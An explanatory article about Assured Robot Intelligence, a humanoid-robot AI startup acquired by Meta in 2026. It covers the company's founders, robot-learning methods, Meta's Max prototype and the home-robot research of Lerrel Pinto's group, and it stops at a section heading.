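# Assured Robot Intelligence: its technology and its founders' research on robot learning

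## What was Assured Robot Intelligence, and what problem was it working on?

Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) was an American startup that developed AI models for humanoid robots. Three university researchers, Lerrel Pinto, Xiaolong Wang and Xuxin Cheng, founded it in 2025. The team worked mainly in San Diego and New York, according to Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026). A summary of a Business Insider report on the trade site humanoid.guide, *Meta humanoid robotics push deepens with ARI AI startup deal*, gives a team of about 20 people and a founding date of May 2025. Meta completed its purchase of ARI on 1 May 2026 for an undisclosed price, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026). Wang wrote that day that the company had begun a year earlier, which fits the May 2025 date. He called its goal "physical AGI",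 by which he meant a general-purpose agent that can do physical work.

### Why robots lack data

ARI was working on a problem caused by a shortage of data: nobody has a store of robot movements comparable to the text used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its developers could use trillions of words that people had put on the internet for other reasons. Those texts already contain the words the model has to learn to produce. Suppose that a humanoid robot has to pick a cup off the kitchen floor and put it in the sink. Plenty of online videos show people doing tasks like this, but they don't record what the robot needs to know, such as how far each of its joints should turn at each moment or how hard its fingers should press. Pinto made the same comparison in *Lerrel Pinto*, MIT Technology Review's 2023 profile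 of him, saying that language models had advanced by using data scraped from the web and that roboticists could not do the same.

Roboticists therefore have to make their own data, which is slow. In 2016 Pinto and Abhinav Gupta, of Carnegie Mellon University, published an experiment in which robots practised grasping objects around the clock and labelled their own successes and failures, without human supervision. MIT Technology Review describes the result as the largest robotics data set in the world at the time. It held about 50,000 attempts and took 700 hours of robot time, or about 50 seconds per attempt. At that pace, one robot working nonstop would need more than a year and a half to reach a million grasps, and the data would not teach it to walk over to the cup or find the sink. In his doctoral thesis, *Data Centric Robot Learning*, Pinto (2019) wrote that the slowness of real robots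 limits even the data they collect by themselves. His solutions then were algorithms that get more out of each hour of robot data, and simulators for cases where collecting real data is impractical.

By February 2026, with ARI under way, Pinto had become more critical of training robots on recordings of people steering them by remote control. The abstract for his Rutgers University talk "Robot Data is Not Enough Data", in Bloustein School's *Guest Speaker Lerrel Pinto* (2026), describes a decade of robot learning that relied on such recordings and argues that this strategy "is hitting a wall". The data is expensive, slow to gather and narrow. Researchers also do not know which demonstrations matter, which seems the more serious problem, because a rich company could buy more recordings and still not know which ones it needs. Pinto wanted robots to learn directly from people, feel what they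 touch, and plan instead of just reacting. The abstract offers no measurements to support these claims, and Pinto was then running a company in the same field, so it is better read as a statement of what he believed would work than as evidence that it would.

### How a robot learns a task

The missing data is for training a **policy**, the function that turns a robot's observations into actions. In the cup example, the observation, *o*, consists of images from the robot's cameras, joint angles from sensors in its joints, and the tilt of its body from a gyroscope. The action, *a*, is usually a target position for every joint, so the policy can be written as *a* = π(*o*). In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's internal numbers, which researchers write together as θ. The policy runs in a loop, many times a second, and each action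 changes what the cameras will see next.

The size of an action depends on the robot's **degrees of freedom**, the independent ways in which its body can move. An elbow that only bends has one, while a shoulder that swings forward, swings sideways and twists has three. A humanoid commonly has between 20 and 40, depending mostly on its hands. If a robot has 30 and its policy issues commands 50 times a second, a 30-second cup task takes 1,500 actions of 30 numbers each, or 45,000 numbers. The policy also cannot set each joint independently, because the robot's weight moves forward when it reaches down, and it will fall unless its hips and ankles compensate.

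**Imitation learning** gets these numbers from demonstrations. A person performs the task, a computer records what the robot sensed and did, and the policy is trained to reproduce the record. The record usually comes from **teleoperation**, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for instance with a headset and hand controllers. No translation is necessary, because the recording pairs the robot's own observations with commands its motors carried out. However, every hour of data takes up a person and a working robot. Teleoperation can also make a robot look more autonomous than it is, since an onlooker may not be able to tell whether a policy or a person is moving the arm. Press photographs from January 2026 show Sprout, a small humanoid from a company that Pinto had co-founded, demonstrating its dexterity. The caption in Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid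 robot* (2026) notes that a person was operating it remotely.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Given a set *D* of recorded pairs of observation and action, it looks for the θ that makes the policy's actions match the demonstrator's as closely as possible on average:

minimise over θ: the average of ‖π_θ(*o*) − *a*‖² over all pairs (*o*, *a*) in *D*

The double bars stand for the distance between the policy's action and the person's. A known flaw of this version is that if half the demonstrators pass the hand to the left of a chair leg and half to the right, the average of their actions runs straight into the leg. Many systems therefore have the policy assign probabilities to a range of possible actions, and train it to give high probability to whatever the person did.

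Both versions have a deeper problem. The objective scores each moment separately, on observations that result from the demonstrator's actions, but when the policy runs on the robot, its own actions affect what it observes next. Suppose the robot's hand drifts a centimetre to the left on its way to the cup. No demonstrator's hand was in quite that position, so the policy has no example to follow and its next action is likely to be worse. The hand drifts further, touches the rim, and the cup rolls under the table, a situation the demonstrations don't cover.

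Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of *T* steps, as long as it is still in familiar situations. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be ε*T*. With ε at one in ten thousand and the 1,500 steps of the cup task, that is 0.15. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake goes wrong too. A first mistake at step *t* has a probability of at most ε and spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Summed over all the steps, the expected number of spoiled ones is at most ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2, or about 113 here. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure but roughly quadruples the second. Real tasks fall somewhere in between, because a slightly crooked grasp often still holds. Researchers can reduce the damage by recording demonstrations in which the person starts from a bad position and corrects it. They can also have the policy output half a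 second of movement at a time, which cuts the 1,500 decisions to 60, though the robot then reacts more slowly if someone moves the cup.

**Reinforcement learning** does not use demonstrations. An engineer writes a numerical reward, for example a point when the cup lands in the sink and a penalty whenever the robot falls, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected total. Because the policy makes mistakes during training, it also learns to recover from them. But training takes an enormous number of attempts, and repeated falls could damage an expensive humanoid. So researchers usually run the trials in a simulator, with thousands of copies of the robot practising at once, and then install the finished policy on the physical robot, a step called **sim-to-real transfer**. The transfer can fail because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, or because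 real motors respond a few milliseconds late. To guard against this, researchers typically vary friction, weights and delays at random during training, so that real conditions are likely to fall within the range covered.

Simulation works better for walking than for handling the cup. A foot meets the ground in a fairly simple way, but fingers roll and slip along a curved, perhaps wet, surface, and small errors in the simulated contact determine whether the grasp holds. The reward is also a problem, because a robot moving at random will almost never get a cup into a sink, so a policy rewarded only for the finished job has no signal to learn from. Many groups therefore use reinforcement learning for legs and balance and imitation for the hands, where the shortage of data matters most.

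Recordings of people could supply training data without a robot in the room, since a person wearing a head-mounted camera can pick up cups all day. The obstacle is the **embodiment gap**, the differences in shape, movement, sensing and appearance between a human body and a robot's. A person squats with a flexible spine and closes five soft fingers around the cup. The robot may have a rigid torso, three hard fingers and a camera mounted at another height, and it might topple if it copied the person's posture exactly. The video also shows skin where the robot's own camera will show metal, and it doesn't show force. The recordings are of no use as training data until someone bridges these differences, so much of ARI's approach depends on how well that can be done.

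Another partial remedy is to borrow an approach from language models. A **foundation model** is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. A **vision-language-action model** applies this idea to robots. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot data. The internet data helps the robot recognise a mug that appears in none of its demonstrations and tell the sink from the dishwasher. It helps little with how to close a hand around the mug, so developers still need recordings of movement.

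### The founders

Before they started a company together, Pinto and Wang both earned doctorates at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where both published with Gupta. Both then did postdoctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley, and became professors in 2020.

Pinto studied mechanical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati before his master's degree and doctorate in robotics, according to *Lerrel Pinto*, his profile at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation of which he is a fellow. His thesis is dated August 2019. The Org's directory entry, *Lerrel Pinto*, lists him at New York University from September 2020, and the course list on his NYU page begins that autumn. He runs a laboratory there whose stated aim is robots that adapt to "the messy world we live in". He was ARI's chief executive, and in February 2026 the Bloustein School still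 introduced him as an assistant professor as well.

ARI was Pinto's second startup. He had earlier co-founded Fauna Robotics in New York, which The Next Web's *Amazon acquires Fauna Robotics and its approachable humanoid Sprout* (2026) described as two years old in March 2026. Quartz reports that he left in 2025. Fauna built both the body and the software of its robot, Sprout, which stands 3.5 feet (about 107 cm) tall, weighs 50 pounds (23 kg) and costs $50,000. Sprout can pick up a toy block or a teddy bear but nothing heavy, and Fauna sold it to laboratories for software development. When Fauna Robotics (2026) announced Sprout on 27 January, after Pinto's departure, it named Disney and Boston Dynamics among the early customers, along with UC San Diego and NYU, the universities where Wang and Pinto taught. Amazon then bought Fauna for an undisclosed price, in a deal that closed in mid-March,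 according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Amazon Acquires Fauna Robotics, Entering Consumer Humanoid Field* (2026). The acquisitions of Fauna and ARI, by two of the largest technology firms, came about six weeks apart.

Wang came to robots from computer vision. According to The Org's *Xiaolong Wang*, he received his master's degree from Sun Yat-sen University in China in 2014 and his doctorate in 2019. UC San Diego's *Xiaolong Wang* also lists the doctorate, without a year, and his arrival there as an assistant professor in 2020. He also worked as a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia. He announced his tenure on 22 May 2025, the month ARI was founded, and since the sale his profile has listed him as research director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI research division. Much of his early work was on training models on video without human labels, which is close to what a robot company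 needs if it hopes to learn from recordings of people. Wang's publication list also includes two papers from 2021 with Pinto and others. One is about policies that keep adapting after deployment, without any reward. The other is about matching the behaviour of one system to that of another with a different body or different physics, which is relevant to both sim-to-real transfer and the embodiment gap.

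Cheng belongs to a younger generation, and news reports of the sale name only Pinto and Wang as co-founders. According to his home page, he took a master's degree in robotics at Carnegie Mellon under Deepak Pathak and also worked at Berkeley with Koushil Sreenath before becoming Wang's doctoral student at UC San Diego. A 2021 paper with Sreenath used reinforcement learning to make a two-legged robot walk. From 2022, he published papers with Pathak on four-legged robots that use an arm, press things with their feet or run obstacle courses. In 2024 he was first author of two papers with Wang, one on whole-body control of humanoids and the other on teleoperating them through a headset.

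## What did ARI build, and how much of it is public?

ARI was building foundation models for humanoid robots. Almost everything public about those models comes from a few sentences by its founders, its buyer and one of its investors. None of them explained how the models worked or gave any performance figures, so the reliability of their statements depends largely on who was speaking and what they could have known.

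### What the founders, Meta and an investor said

Wang gave the fullest account in the 1 May 2026 post announcing the sale. *Meta Pushes into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup* (Waters, 2026) reproduces the main part. Wang wrote that ARI had aimed at "physical AGI" from the start, and that "deep customer engagements and real-world deployments" had convinced the team that it needed to train a single general-purpose agent. He also expressed the belief that the agent would be humanoid and that scaling would come from "learning directly from human experience, not teleoperation alone".

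Wang presented the need for generality as a lesson from customers, but he offered the humanoid body and the human data only as things the team believed. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push* reports that the customer projects also showed that humanoid designs work best, which Wang did not write. His sentence about teleoperation concerns where training data comes from, but eWeek's *Meta Buys Robotics Startup ARI in Push Toward ‘Physical AGI’* takes it to mean that useful robots can't be "remote-controlled puppets". A policy trained entirely on teleoperated demonstrations can run without a human operator, and Wang's word "alone" leaves open whether ARI used such demonstrations too.

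In his own post, Pinto described ARI's stack (its full set of software, presumably from recording people to moving the robot) as condensing human experience into "actionable tokens" that allow quick adaptation. Of these statements, this one comes closest to describing a mechanism.

In one of Meta's two statements to the press, which Bloomberg carried, a spokesperson said ARI was at the frontier of intelligence that lets robots "understand, predict and adapt to human behaviors in complex and dynamic environments". This could describe a robot that keeps out of people's way in a busy kitchen. It could equally be a loose description of learning from human recordings, because a model trained on them learns to predict what a person's hands will do next.

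The other statement, in TechCrunch's report *Meta buys robotics startup to bolster its humanoid AI ambitions*, is that Meta expected Pinto and Wang's team to bring expertise in designing models for robot control, self-learning and whole-body humanoid control. This describes what Meta hoped to get from the team, not what ARI already had working. "Self-learning" is also vague. SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026) explains it as learning new tasks through trial and error, which would make it reinforcement learning. The term would also fit Pinto's 2016 grasping robots, which labelled their own successes and failures.

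The most specific account of the skills ARI worked on comes from Nick Crance, a partner at AIX Ventures, which humanoid.guide identifies as the first institutional investor to commit to ARI. He told Business Insider that the startup focused on high-precision dexterity and manipulation, according to Index.vn's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to advance humanoid robotics efforts*. Crance had probably seen more of ARI's robots than any reporter had, but he also had a stake in the company's reputation. The term "high-precision" is also vague, since it could describe a robot that threads a needle or one that reliably finds the handle of a mug.

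It is unclear which work ARI meant its robots to do. TechCrunch described the company as building models for household chores. *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company To Fast-track Humanoid Robot Development* (Nayar, 2026) quotes the phrase "high-value labor markets" from ARI's website, which suggests factories or warehouses more than kitchens. A general-purpose agent would cover both, but a company of about 20 people has to choose where to test first, and the customers Wang mentioned were more likely to be businesses than households.

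### What "actionable tokens" could mean

In a language model, a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one, that the model handles as a single unit from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers also use the term for compact units of image or movement data that a model can take in or produce. "Actionable" presumably means that a robot can turn the token into movement. Pinto did not define the phrase, so the designs below are interpretations consistent with his description.

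One possibility is a vocabulary of movements. The humanoid in the cup example has 30 degrees of freedom and receives 50 commands a second, so half a second of its movement consists of 25 × 30 = 750 numbers. Call that stretch of movement *x*. A neural network *E*, the encoder, compresses *x* into a short list of numbers, and the system replaces that list with the closest entry in a learned table *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*_K:

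*k* = the entry number for which ‖*E*(*x*) − *e*_k‖ is smallest

The number *k* is the token. A second network *D*, the decoder, turns the entry *e*_k back into movement, and training adjusts both networks and the table until *D*(*e*_k) is close to *x*. One token for 750 numbers would be too coarse, so a designer might use eight. With a table of 1,024 entries, eight tokens can represent 2⁸⁰ different movements, and the 30-second cup task takes 480 tokens instead of 45,000 numbers. The kind of model that predicts the next word can then predict the next token.

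Human experience would enter through a second encoder, trained on recordings of people's wrists and fingers, that uses the same table. If a person and a robot reaching for a cup produce the same tokens, a model can learn the order of the tokens from people, and the robot's decoder can work out the joint angles. Moving to a new robot would then mean training a new decoder on a modest amount of that robot's data, which would explain "quick adaptation". But nothing in the formula makes the two bodies share entries. Training could just as well use one half of the table for people and the other half for robots, and then the robot would learn nothing from the human data. The designer has to force the overlap, for instance by describing both bodies by the position of the hand in space.

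Pinto had already worked on a different solution at NYU. Point Policy, which Pinto wrote about on Bluesky in February 2025, represents both human demonstrators and robots by a small number of key points. For the cup, these might be a few points on the rim and handle and a few on the fingers. A point on a fingertip has a position in space whether the finger is skin or metal, so the method removes much of the visible difference between the bodies before training begins. The tokens in ARI's stack could be such points and their paths. According to Pinto, a person still has to mark a few points. The positions also don't record how hard the finger presses.

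A third design would use ordinary video instead of motion recordings. An encoder looks at two successive frames and produces a short code, and a second network must predict the later frame from the earlier one plus that code. Since the earlier frame already shows the scene, the code has to carry whatever changed, ideally the movement of the hand. This would make far more human experience usable for training than any set of motion recordings. But when the wearer of a head camera turns their head, most of the picture changes, and the code may describe that turn instead of the hand's movement.

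Pinto's earlier work gives some reason to favour key points, while the word "condenses" fits a learned vocabulary better. ARI may have combined them or done something else. Each version keeps only the part of the person's actions that a robot can use, and it's unclear from Pinto's phrase what ARI discarded. "Quick" isn't quantified either. Adapting to a new task with ten minutes of robot data would be a notable result, but if it took ten days of data, ARI would be close to the teleoperation it wanted to move beyond.

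### What "physical AGI" leaves open

TechCrunch gives the usual definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which AI matches or exceeds human intelligence across all domains. Applied strictly to physical work, that would include roofing, sewing, nursing and repairing old cars, along with the judgement each job needs. Wang's "general-purpose physical agent" could also mean something much weaker, such as one model that does many ordinary chores and learns new ones with little extra data. People disagree about whether these goals are a few years or decades apart, and ARI never specified which it meant.

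The phrase "physical AGI" commits ARI to building an agent that can move objects and succeed at tasks outside its training set. A machine built for one job, such as folding towels, would not qualify, nor would a system that only converses or plans on a screen. The robot does not have to be a humanoid. A wheeled base with two arms that could do any household job would satisfy most meanings of the phrase, and Wang describes the human shape as a belief about the best way to get there.

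Reliability is a larger gap than it may seem. A robot that succeeds at 99% of its grasps would look excellent in a demonstration video, but if clearing a table takes 20 grasps, it would finish without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Even if it completed 99% of whole chores, a robot given 30 chores a day would fail about twice a week. Whether a family kept it would depend on whether it dropped a towel or spilled a pan of hot oil. Wang set no target for either success rate.

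ARI did not propose a test either. A useful one would fix the list of tasks after training had ended, use homes the robot had never entered, and count every time a person stepped in. It would also need many trials. If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that record at the usual 95% level satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. To show that its robot fails less than once in a thousand tries, a company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of robot time for a single kind of task. A startup with 20 staff could perhaps manage that for one task, but hardly for the range that the word "general" implies. So a customer or a rival could learn from the term "physical AGI" what ARI was aiming for, but could not use it to judge whether ARI had achieved it.

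### What is missing from the record

ARI's website was a single page with no information about its software, as SiliconANGLE noted on the day of the sale. The company has no known paper, released model or benchmark result, and it named no customers. Neither its founders nor Meta has said publicly which robot its models ran on, how many hours of human recordings it had, or how much of its data came from teleoperation.

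The lack of detail about customer deployments is the most frustrating gap, since Wang gave them as his reason for pursuing a general agent. A "deployment" might be a robot working shifts in a warehouse for months, or an arm that spent a week on a customer's bench with ARI's engineers beside it. The lesson he drew is believable in either case, because a small company whose customers each want a different task will soon find that training a separate policy for each one doesn't pay. But the lesson would be just as believable if the deployments had gone badly, and Wang did not report how they went.

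Staff pages add little. Erciyes, who finished a master's degree at NYU in May 2025, lists himself as a founding research engineer at a "Stealth Robotics Startup" (one that avoids publicity). At NYU he worked under Pinto on touch sensing and on robots that move around while handling objects. The startup is probably ARI, given the date and his connection to Pinto, but his page doesn't name it. His background indicates what skills the company had hired. It doesn't establish that ARI built a robot that used touch, and neither does eFlesh, a touch sensor from Pinto's NYU laboratory.

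Where information about ARI was missing, journalists sometimes drew on the founders' university research. SiliconANGLE recalled a talk in which Wang presented his team's system for controlling a humanoid through a virtual reality headset, where the robot's cameras turn with the wearer's head. It suggested that Meta might have bought ARI to let people steer humanoids with its smart glasses and wristband. Meta does sell such devices, which gives the idea some support, but the system came from academic research and the link to the purchase is the outlet's guess. The idea also fits poorly with Wang's hope of relying less on teleoperation. He wrote that Meta's "ecosystem" had the key components for ARI's plan, but he didn't name them. If he meant the glasses, their cameras could be more useful to him for recording what wearers do with their hands than for steering robots, although that is also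 a guess.

The sources also differ on the company's funding and location. Fundbat's *Assured Robot Intelligence*, an entry in an online directory of startups, puts the company in San Francisco, dates its founding to April 2025 and lists a single funding round of $63 million on 15 September 2025. The entry attributes its figures to announcements, press coverage and filings but cites no specific document. TechCrunch reported that AIX Ventures took part in a seed round, a startup's first substantial investment, and described the amount as undisclosed. Both accounts could be true, since someone may have learned a sum that the company kept private, but the $63 million figure is not reliable without a filing or a named source.

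The better evidence is against Fundbat on ARI's location and founding date. SiliconANGLE and Business Insider both place the company in San Diego, and the May 2025 founding date appears in the account of AIX's early investment.

### At Meta, and the Max prototype

Meta took on ARI's entire staff, The Decoder reported, and placed the team in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that had released the language model Muse Spark in April 2026. According to Bloomberg, the team was to work closely with Meta Robotics Studio, a group Meta set up in 2025 to develop the underlying technology for humanoids. SiliconANGLE counts the studio as part of the same division. Waters judged that Meta wanted people and expertise more than a finished product, which seems right, since ARI had no public product. It is unknown whether Meta kept using ARI's models or only employed the people who had made them.

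Meta's plans for humanoids were also unsettled. SiliconANGLE cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta did not intend to launch its own humanoid and hoped to supply software and components to other manufacturers, much as Qualcomm supplies chips to makers of Android phones. TechCrunch cites a leaked memo from about the same time that discussed building a consumer humanoid, including the hardware. A company could pursue both plans for a while, because it needs its own robot to test its software.

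More details of the second plan emerged on 31 October 2026, when The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push* reported, citing people familiar with the project, that Meta had built a prototype for use in homes with Fourier, a Chinese robotics company. Its internal name is Max. It stands about 1.5 metres tall, weighs about 48 kilograms and took three months to build, according to TMTPost's *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”*, a Chinese summary of the report. It runs on Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that it also has a speaker, a display that shows facial expressions, and hands designed to pick up small objects. Work began in September on Max 2, a successor with a new torso and hands, a projector, and extra sensors for climbing stairs.

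Most of this comes from The Information's unnamed sources, even where other outlets repeated it. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *The Information Reports Meta Built a Humanoid Prototype With Fourier* (2026). Meta confirmed that it was working with Fourier, as PCWPlus.hu's *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026) reported, but it called the work research and experimentation and said it did not plan to sell these machines. TMTPost, citing The Information, reports that the project's eventual goal is a consumer product, with no launch date. Both can be true, since Meta could decline to sell its prototypes and still want to sell a product developed from them. TMTPost also reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has described humanoids inside the company as the physical embodiment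 of Muse, its AI agent for consumers.

Newsroom America reports that Max was designed to help with chores. The headline of Chen (2026), *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores*, goes slightly further than the evidence. Neither Newsroom America nor TMTPost lists the chores, gives a success rate, or says whether a person was steering the robot when Meta showed it to employees.

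The accounts of Max in Newsroom America and TMTPost don't mention ARI, Pinto or Wang. TMTPost reports that Max has its own software platform for motion control, but doesn't identify who wrote it. ARI's team could have, since whole-body control of a humanoid is what Meta said it wanted from them, and the timing allows it. PCWPlus.hu dates the internal showing to late August, so a three-month build would have started around late May at the latest, and Pinto and Wang's team could have been at Meta for several weeks by then. The software could also have come from Fourier, which builds humanoids itself, or from Meta Robotics Studio, which existed before ARI arrived.

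## How did Pinto's group get robots to work in homes they had never seen?

Pinto and his colleagues got robots to work in unfamiliar homes mainly by collecting data in many different places, first with cheap robots and later with a hand-held gripper that needed no robot. The work began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015 and moved with Pinto to New York University. Most of it predates ARI, and nobody has said how much of it the company used. But the group published its designs in detail, including the price of the screws, so readers can see which problems Pinto had solved before he started a company and which kept recurring.

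### From a laboratory table to real homes

The experiment with 50,000 grasps, which made Pinto well known, first appeared online in September 2015. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) used Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, at a white table with objects scattered on it. For each attempt, software found a region of the table that seemed to contain something, and an arm moved to 25 cm above it. The software then chose a random point in that region and a random angle for the two-fingered gripper. The arm went down, closed the gripper and rose 20 cm, and force readings from the gripper showed whether it was holding anything. A computer stored the result as a label for the camera images. People only had to switch the robot on and put objects on the table, so the robot could run for eight to ten hours a day.

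Only 8% of 40,287 random grasp attempts succeeded, so Pinto and Gupta trained a neural network on these attempts and used it to choose the next 7,307, of which 38% succeeded. The failures in this second batch were especially useful for training because the network had rated those grasps as promising. About 2,000 attempts chosen by the network improved its accuracy more than 20,000 random ones.

The network took a small square of the image around a possible grasp point as input and gave a separate score to each of 18 angles, from 0° to 170° in steps of 10°. It scored the angles separately because many objects have several good ones. A gripper can hold a square box at 0° or at 90°, for example, and a network trained to output a single angle might give 45°, across the corners. Each attempt had tested only one angle, so training adjusted only the score for that angle. To pick something up, the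 robot's software scored many squares and chose the point and angle with the highest score. In 150 tries, Baxter lifted 66% of objects it had never handled and 73% of familiar ones in new conditions.

The earlier data all came from one table, and Gupta, Murali and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robot Learning in Homes* that it was too uniform for a network to learn to distinguish what matters in a grasp from the background. The team, which included Pinto, built robots for less than $3,000 each from a small arm and a wheeled base, and gathered data on about 28,000 grasps in six homes. They tested the trained network in three other homes, on 20 new objects in four positions each. It succeeded at 62% of grasps, compared with 18% for a network trained on the Baxter data. DexNet, a leading grasping system of the time, reached 29%, partly because it relied on precise depth images, which daylight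 made noisy.

The comparison with Baxter isn't quite fair, since that data came from a different robot as well as a different place. A second test isolated the effect of place by using data from the same cheap robots in a laboratory and in homes. The team trained one network on each set of data and had both predict whether recorded grasps would succeed. On grasps in homes, the network trained on laboratory data was right 56% of the time, while the one trained on the more varied home data was right 73% of the time. On laboratory grasps, both were right 71% of the time.

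Cheap arms brought a problem of their own. They often closed slightly to one side of the chosen point, so the label "success" belonged to a different spot from the one in the record. The team treated the true spot, *z*, as unknown and summed over nine candidates near the intended one:

P(success) = Σ_z P(success | gripper closed at *z*) × P(*z* | robot, scene)

One network estimated the first probability, and a second learned how each robot tended to miss. The method performed about 10% better than one that assumed the labels were correct.

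### Dobb-E: five minutes of demonstrations

A robot can practise grasping alone for weeks because each grasp is a single choice of point and angle. But random attempts would almost never produce the continuous movement needed to open an air fryer. For such tasks, Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023) switched from trial and error to imitation learning in *On Bringing Robots Home*. Their system, Dobb-E, ran on the Stretch, a $24,000 commercial robot that weighed 23 kg and had one arm on a wheeled base.

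To record demonstrations, the team built a tool called the Stick. It is a $25 reacher-grabber, the kind people use to pick up litter, with some 3D-printed parts and an iPhone attached. While someone opens a drawer with it, the phone records colour video, the distance to the surfaces in view, and its own position and rotation. The Stretch carries an iPhone in an identical mount above a matching gripper, so the camera records almost the same picture whether a person or the robot is doing the task.

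This design doesn't need teleoperation, and it avoids most of the embodiment gap because the demonstrator works with a copy of the robot's hand. But someone still has to do the chore with a tool that has two stiff fingers, solely to produce data. Wang later described ARI's way forward as learning from ordinary human activity instead.

Volunteers used the Stick to record 5,620 demonstrations, 13 hours in total, in 22 New York homes. The team used the images, without labels, to pretrain a visual encoder, a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers. The encoder learned to produce similar numbers for two altered copies of the same image and different numbers for different images. This taught it what handles and worktops look like from a gripper's point of view, but not how to move the robot. In the team's comparisons, using this encoder raised success by at least 23% over encoders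 pretrained on much larger sets of internet images.

To teach Dobb-E a task in a new home, a person recorded 24 demonstrations from slightly different starting positions. This took about five minutes and produced 91 seconds of movement on average. A computer then spent five minutes processing the recordings and about 20 minutes using plain behaviour cloning to fine-tune the encoder together with a small network that chose the actions. For each image, the finished policy gave seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far it should open.

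The team tried 109 tasks in ten homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task. The average success rate was 81%, and the robot succeeded at least half the time on 102 tasks. Each policy had first trained on demonstrations of the same task in the same room, so these figures measure how fast the robot could learn in an unfamiliar home rather than its zero-shot performance. The team also placed the robot in front of its target and reset the scene between trials. Most tasks were brief, with demonstrations averaging about four seconds in the group's own test setup.

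Dobb-E's success rate depended heavily on the type of movement. It closed air fryers and flipped cushions every time, but succeeded only 56% of the time when picking up an object and placing it elsewhere required movement and rotation in every direction. It did worse on longer tasks. In laboratory trials, it put a cup in a drawer and closed the drawer 6 times out of 10, but put a muffin in a toaster oven only once.

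Many of the failures would have been hard to predict in a laboratory. In one home, the robot's arm cast a strong shadow on an air fryer and the policy failed until someone turned on an overhead light. In another home, a shiny air fryer reflected the demonstrator during recording and the robot during the test, and all ten trials failed. At a window with vertical blinds, the phone's depth sensor gave meaningless readings for the darkness outside. The policy succeeded in two of ten trials there, and in all ten when the team removed the depth data.

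Dobb-E also had no memory, because its policy received only the current image. When it had to move an object between two identical shelves, its view just after picking the object up looked the same as its view just before putting it down, so the gripper kept moving past the destination. It failed all ten trials. After the team placed a red book on the target shelf and trained on that scene, it succeeded in seven. The robot's arm also could not work much above one metre, and pulling hard on a high door handle started to tip the robot over.

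Shafiullah and colleagues hoped that owners would eventually teach their own robots, so the quality of beginners' demonstrations mattered. They asked two novices to record data for two tasks each. Policies trained on the novices' first recordings succeeded 10% and 0% of the time. Policies trained on their second recordings succeeded 70% and 90% of the time, close to the results from the team's own data on those tasks. The novices evidently learned quickly, though two people are too few to show how long most owners would need to practise.

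### OK-Robot: no training at all

Dobb-E still needed a person to demonstrate every task in every home. In *OK-Robot*, Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) tried to do without demonstrations. To control a Stretch, they combined models that other groups had already trained on large public datasets. The system could only pick up a named object and drop it in or on a named place.

Someone first scanned the room with an iPhone, which took less than a minute. An object detector found the objects in each frame. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, then turned the image of each object into a vector, a long list of numbers. CLIP gives a picture of a green bottle and the words "green bottle" similar vectors. The software stored the objects' vectors in a 3D map made of 5 cm cubes. When a user asked for an object, CLIP converted the request into a vector *t*, and the software sent the robot to the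 cube whose vector *v* gave the largest dot product *t* · *v*.

The robot then had to stop near enough to reach the object, with room to move its gripper. The software gave each possible position a cost and chose the lowest:

cost = *d* + 8 × (40 − min(*d*, 40)) + 8/*b*

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *b* is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The last term applies only within 30 units of an obstacle. If *d* is more than 40, the middle term is zero and the cost rises with distance. If *d* is less than 40, the first two terms add up to 320 − 7*d*, which falls as the robot backs away. In open space, the best position is therefore exactly 40 units from the object. The units are presumably centimetres, given the length of the arm.

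Once the robot was in position, a pretrained model called AnyGrasp proposed grasps for everything in view. A second model marked which pixels belonged to the requested object, and the software discarded grasps on anything else. It favoured horizontal grasps because they tolerate small errors in the alignment of camera and arm. To drop the object, the robot opened its gripper about 20 cm above the target. On average, the robot completed its first delivery less than ten minutes after arriving in a new home.

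The team made 171 attempts in ten homes, using objects they found there, and 58.5% succeeded. The winner of a 2023 competition in a similar task had reached 33%. After the team tidied up and excluded ambiguous or hard-to-reach objects, success rose to 82.4%. The 58.5% figure is the better guide to ordinary life, because few households will tidy up before using the robot.

Liu and colleagues found that the most common failure was retrieving the wrong object from the map (9.3%), followed by grasps that the arm could not carry out well (8.0%) and problems with the robot's hardware (7.5%). The map was sensitive to wording, so a search for "grey eye glass box" failed while "grey eyeglass box" worked. The gripper could not pick up flat things such as books and chocolate bars, and a full bottle of dish soap was too heavy for the arm. The software never checked whether a step had worked, so if any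 step failed, so did the whole delivery.

### Robot Utility Models: many places, one skill

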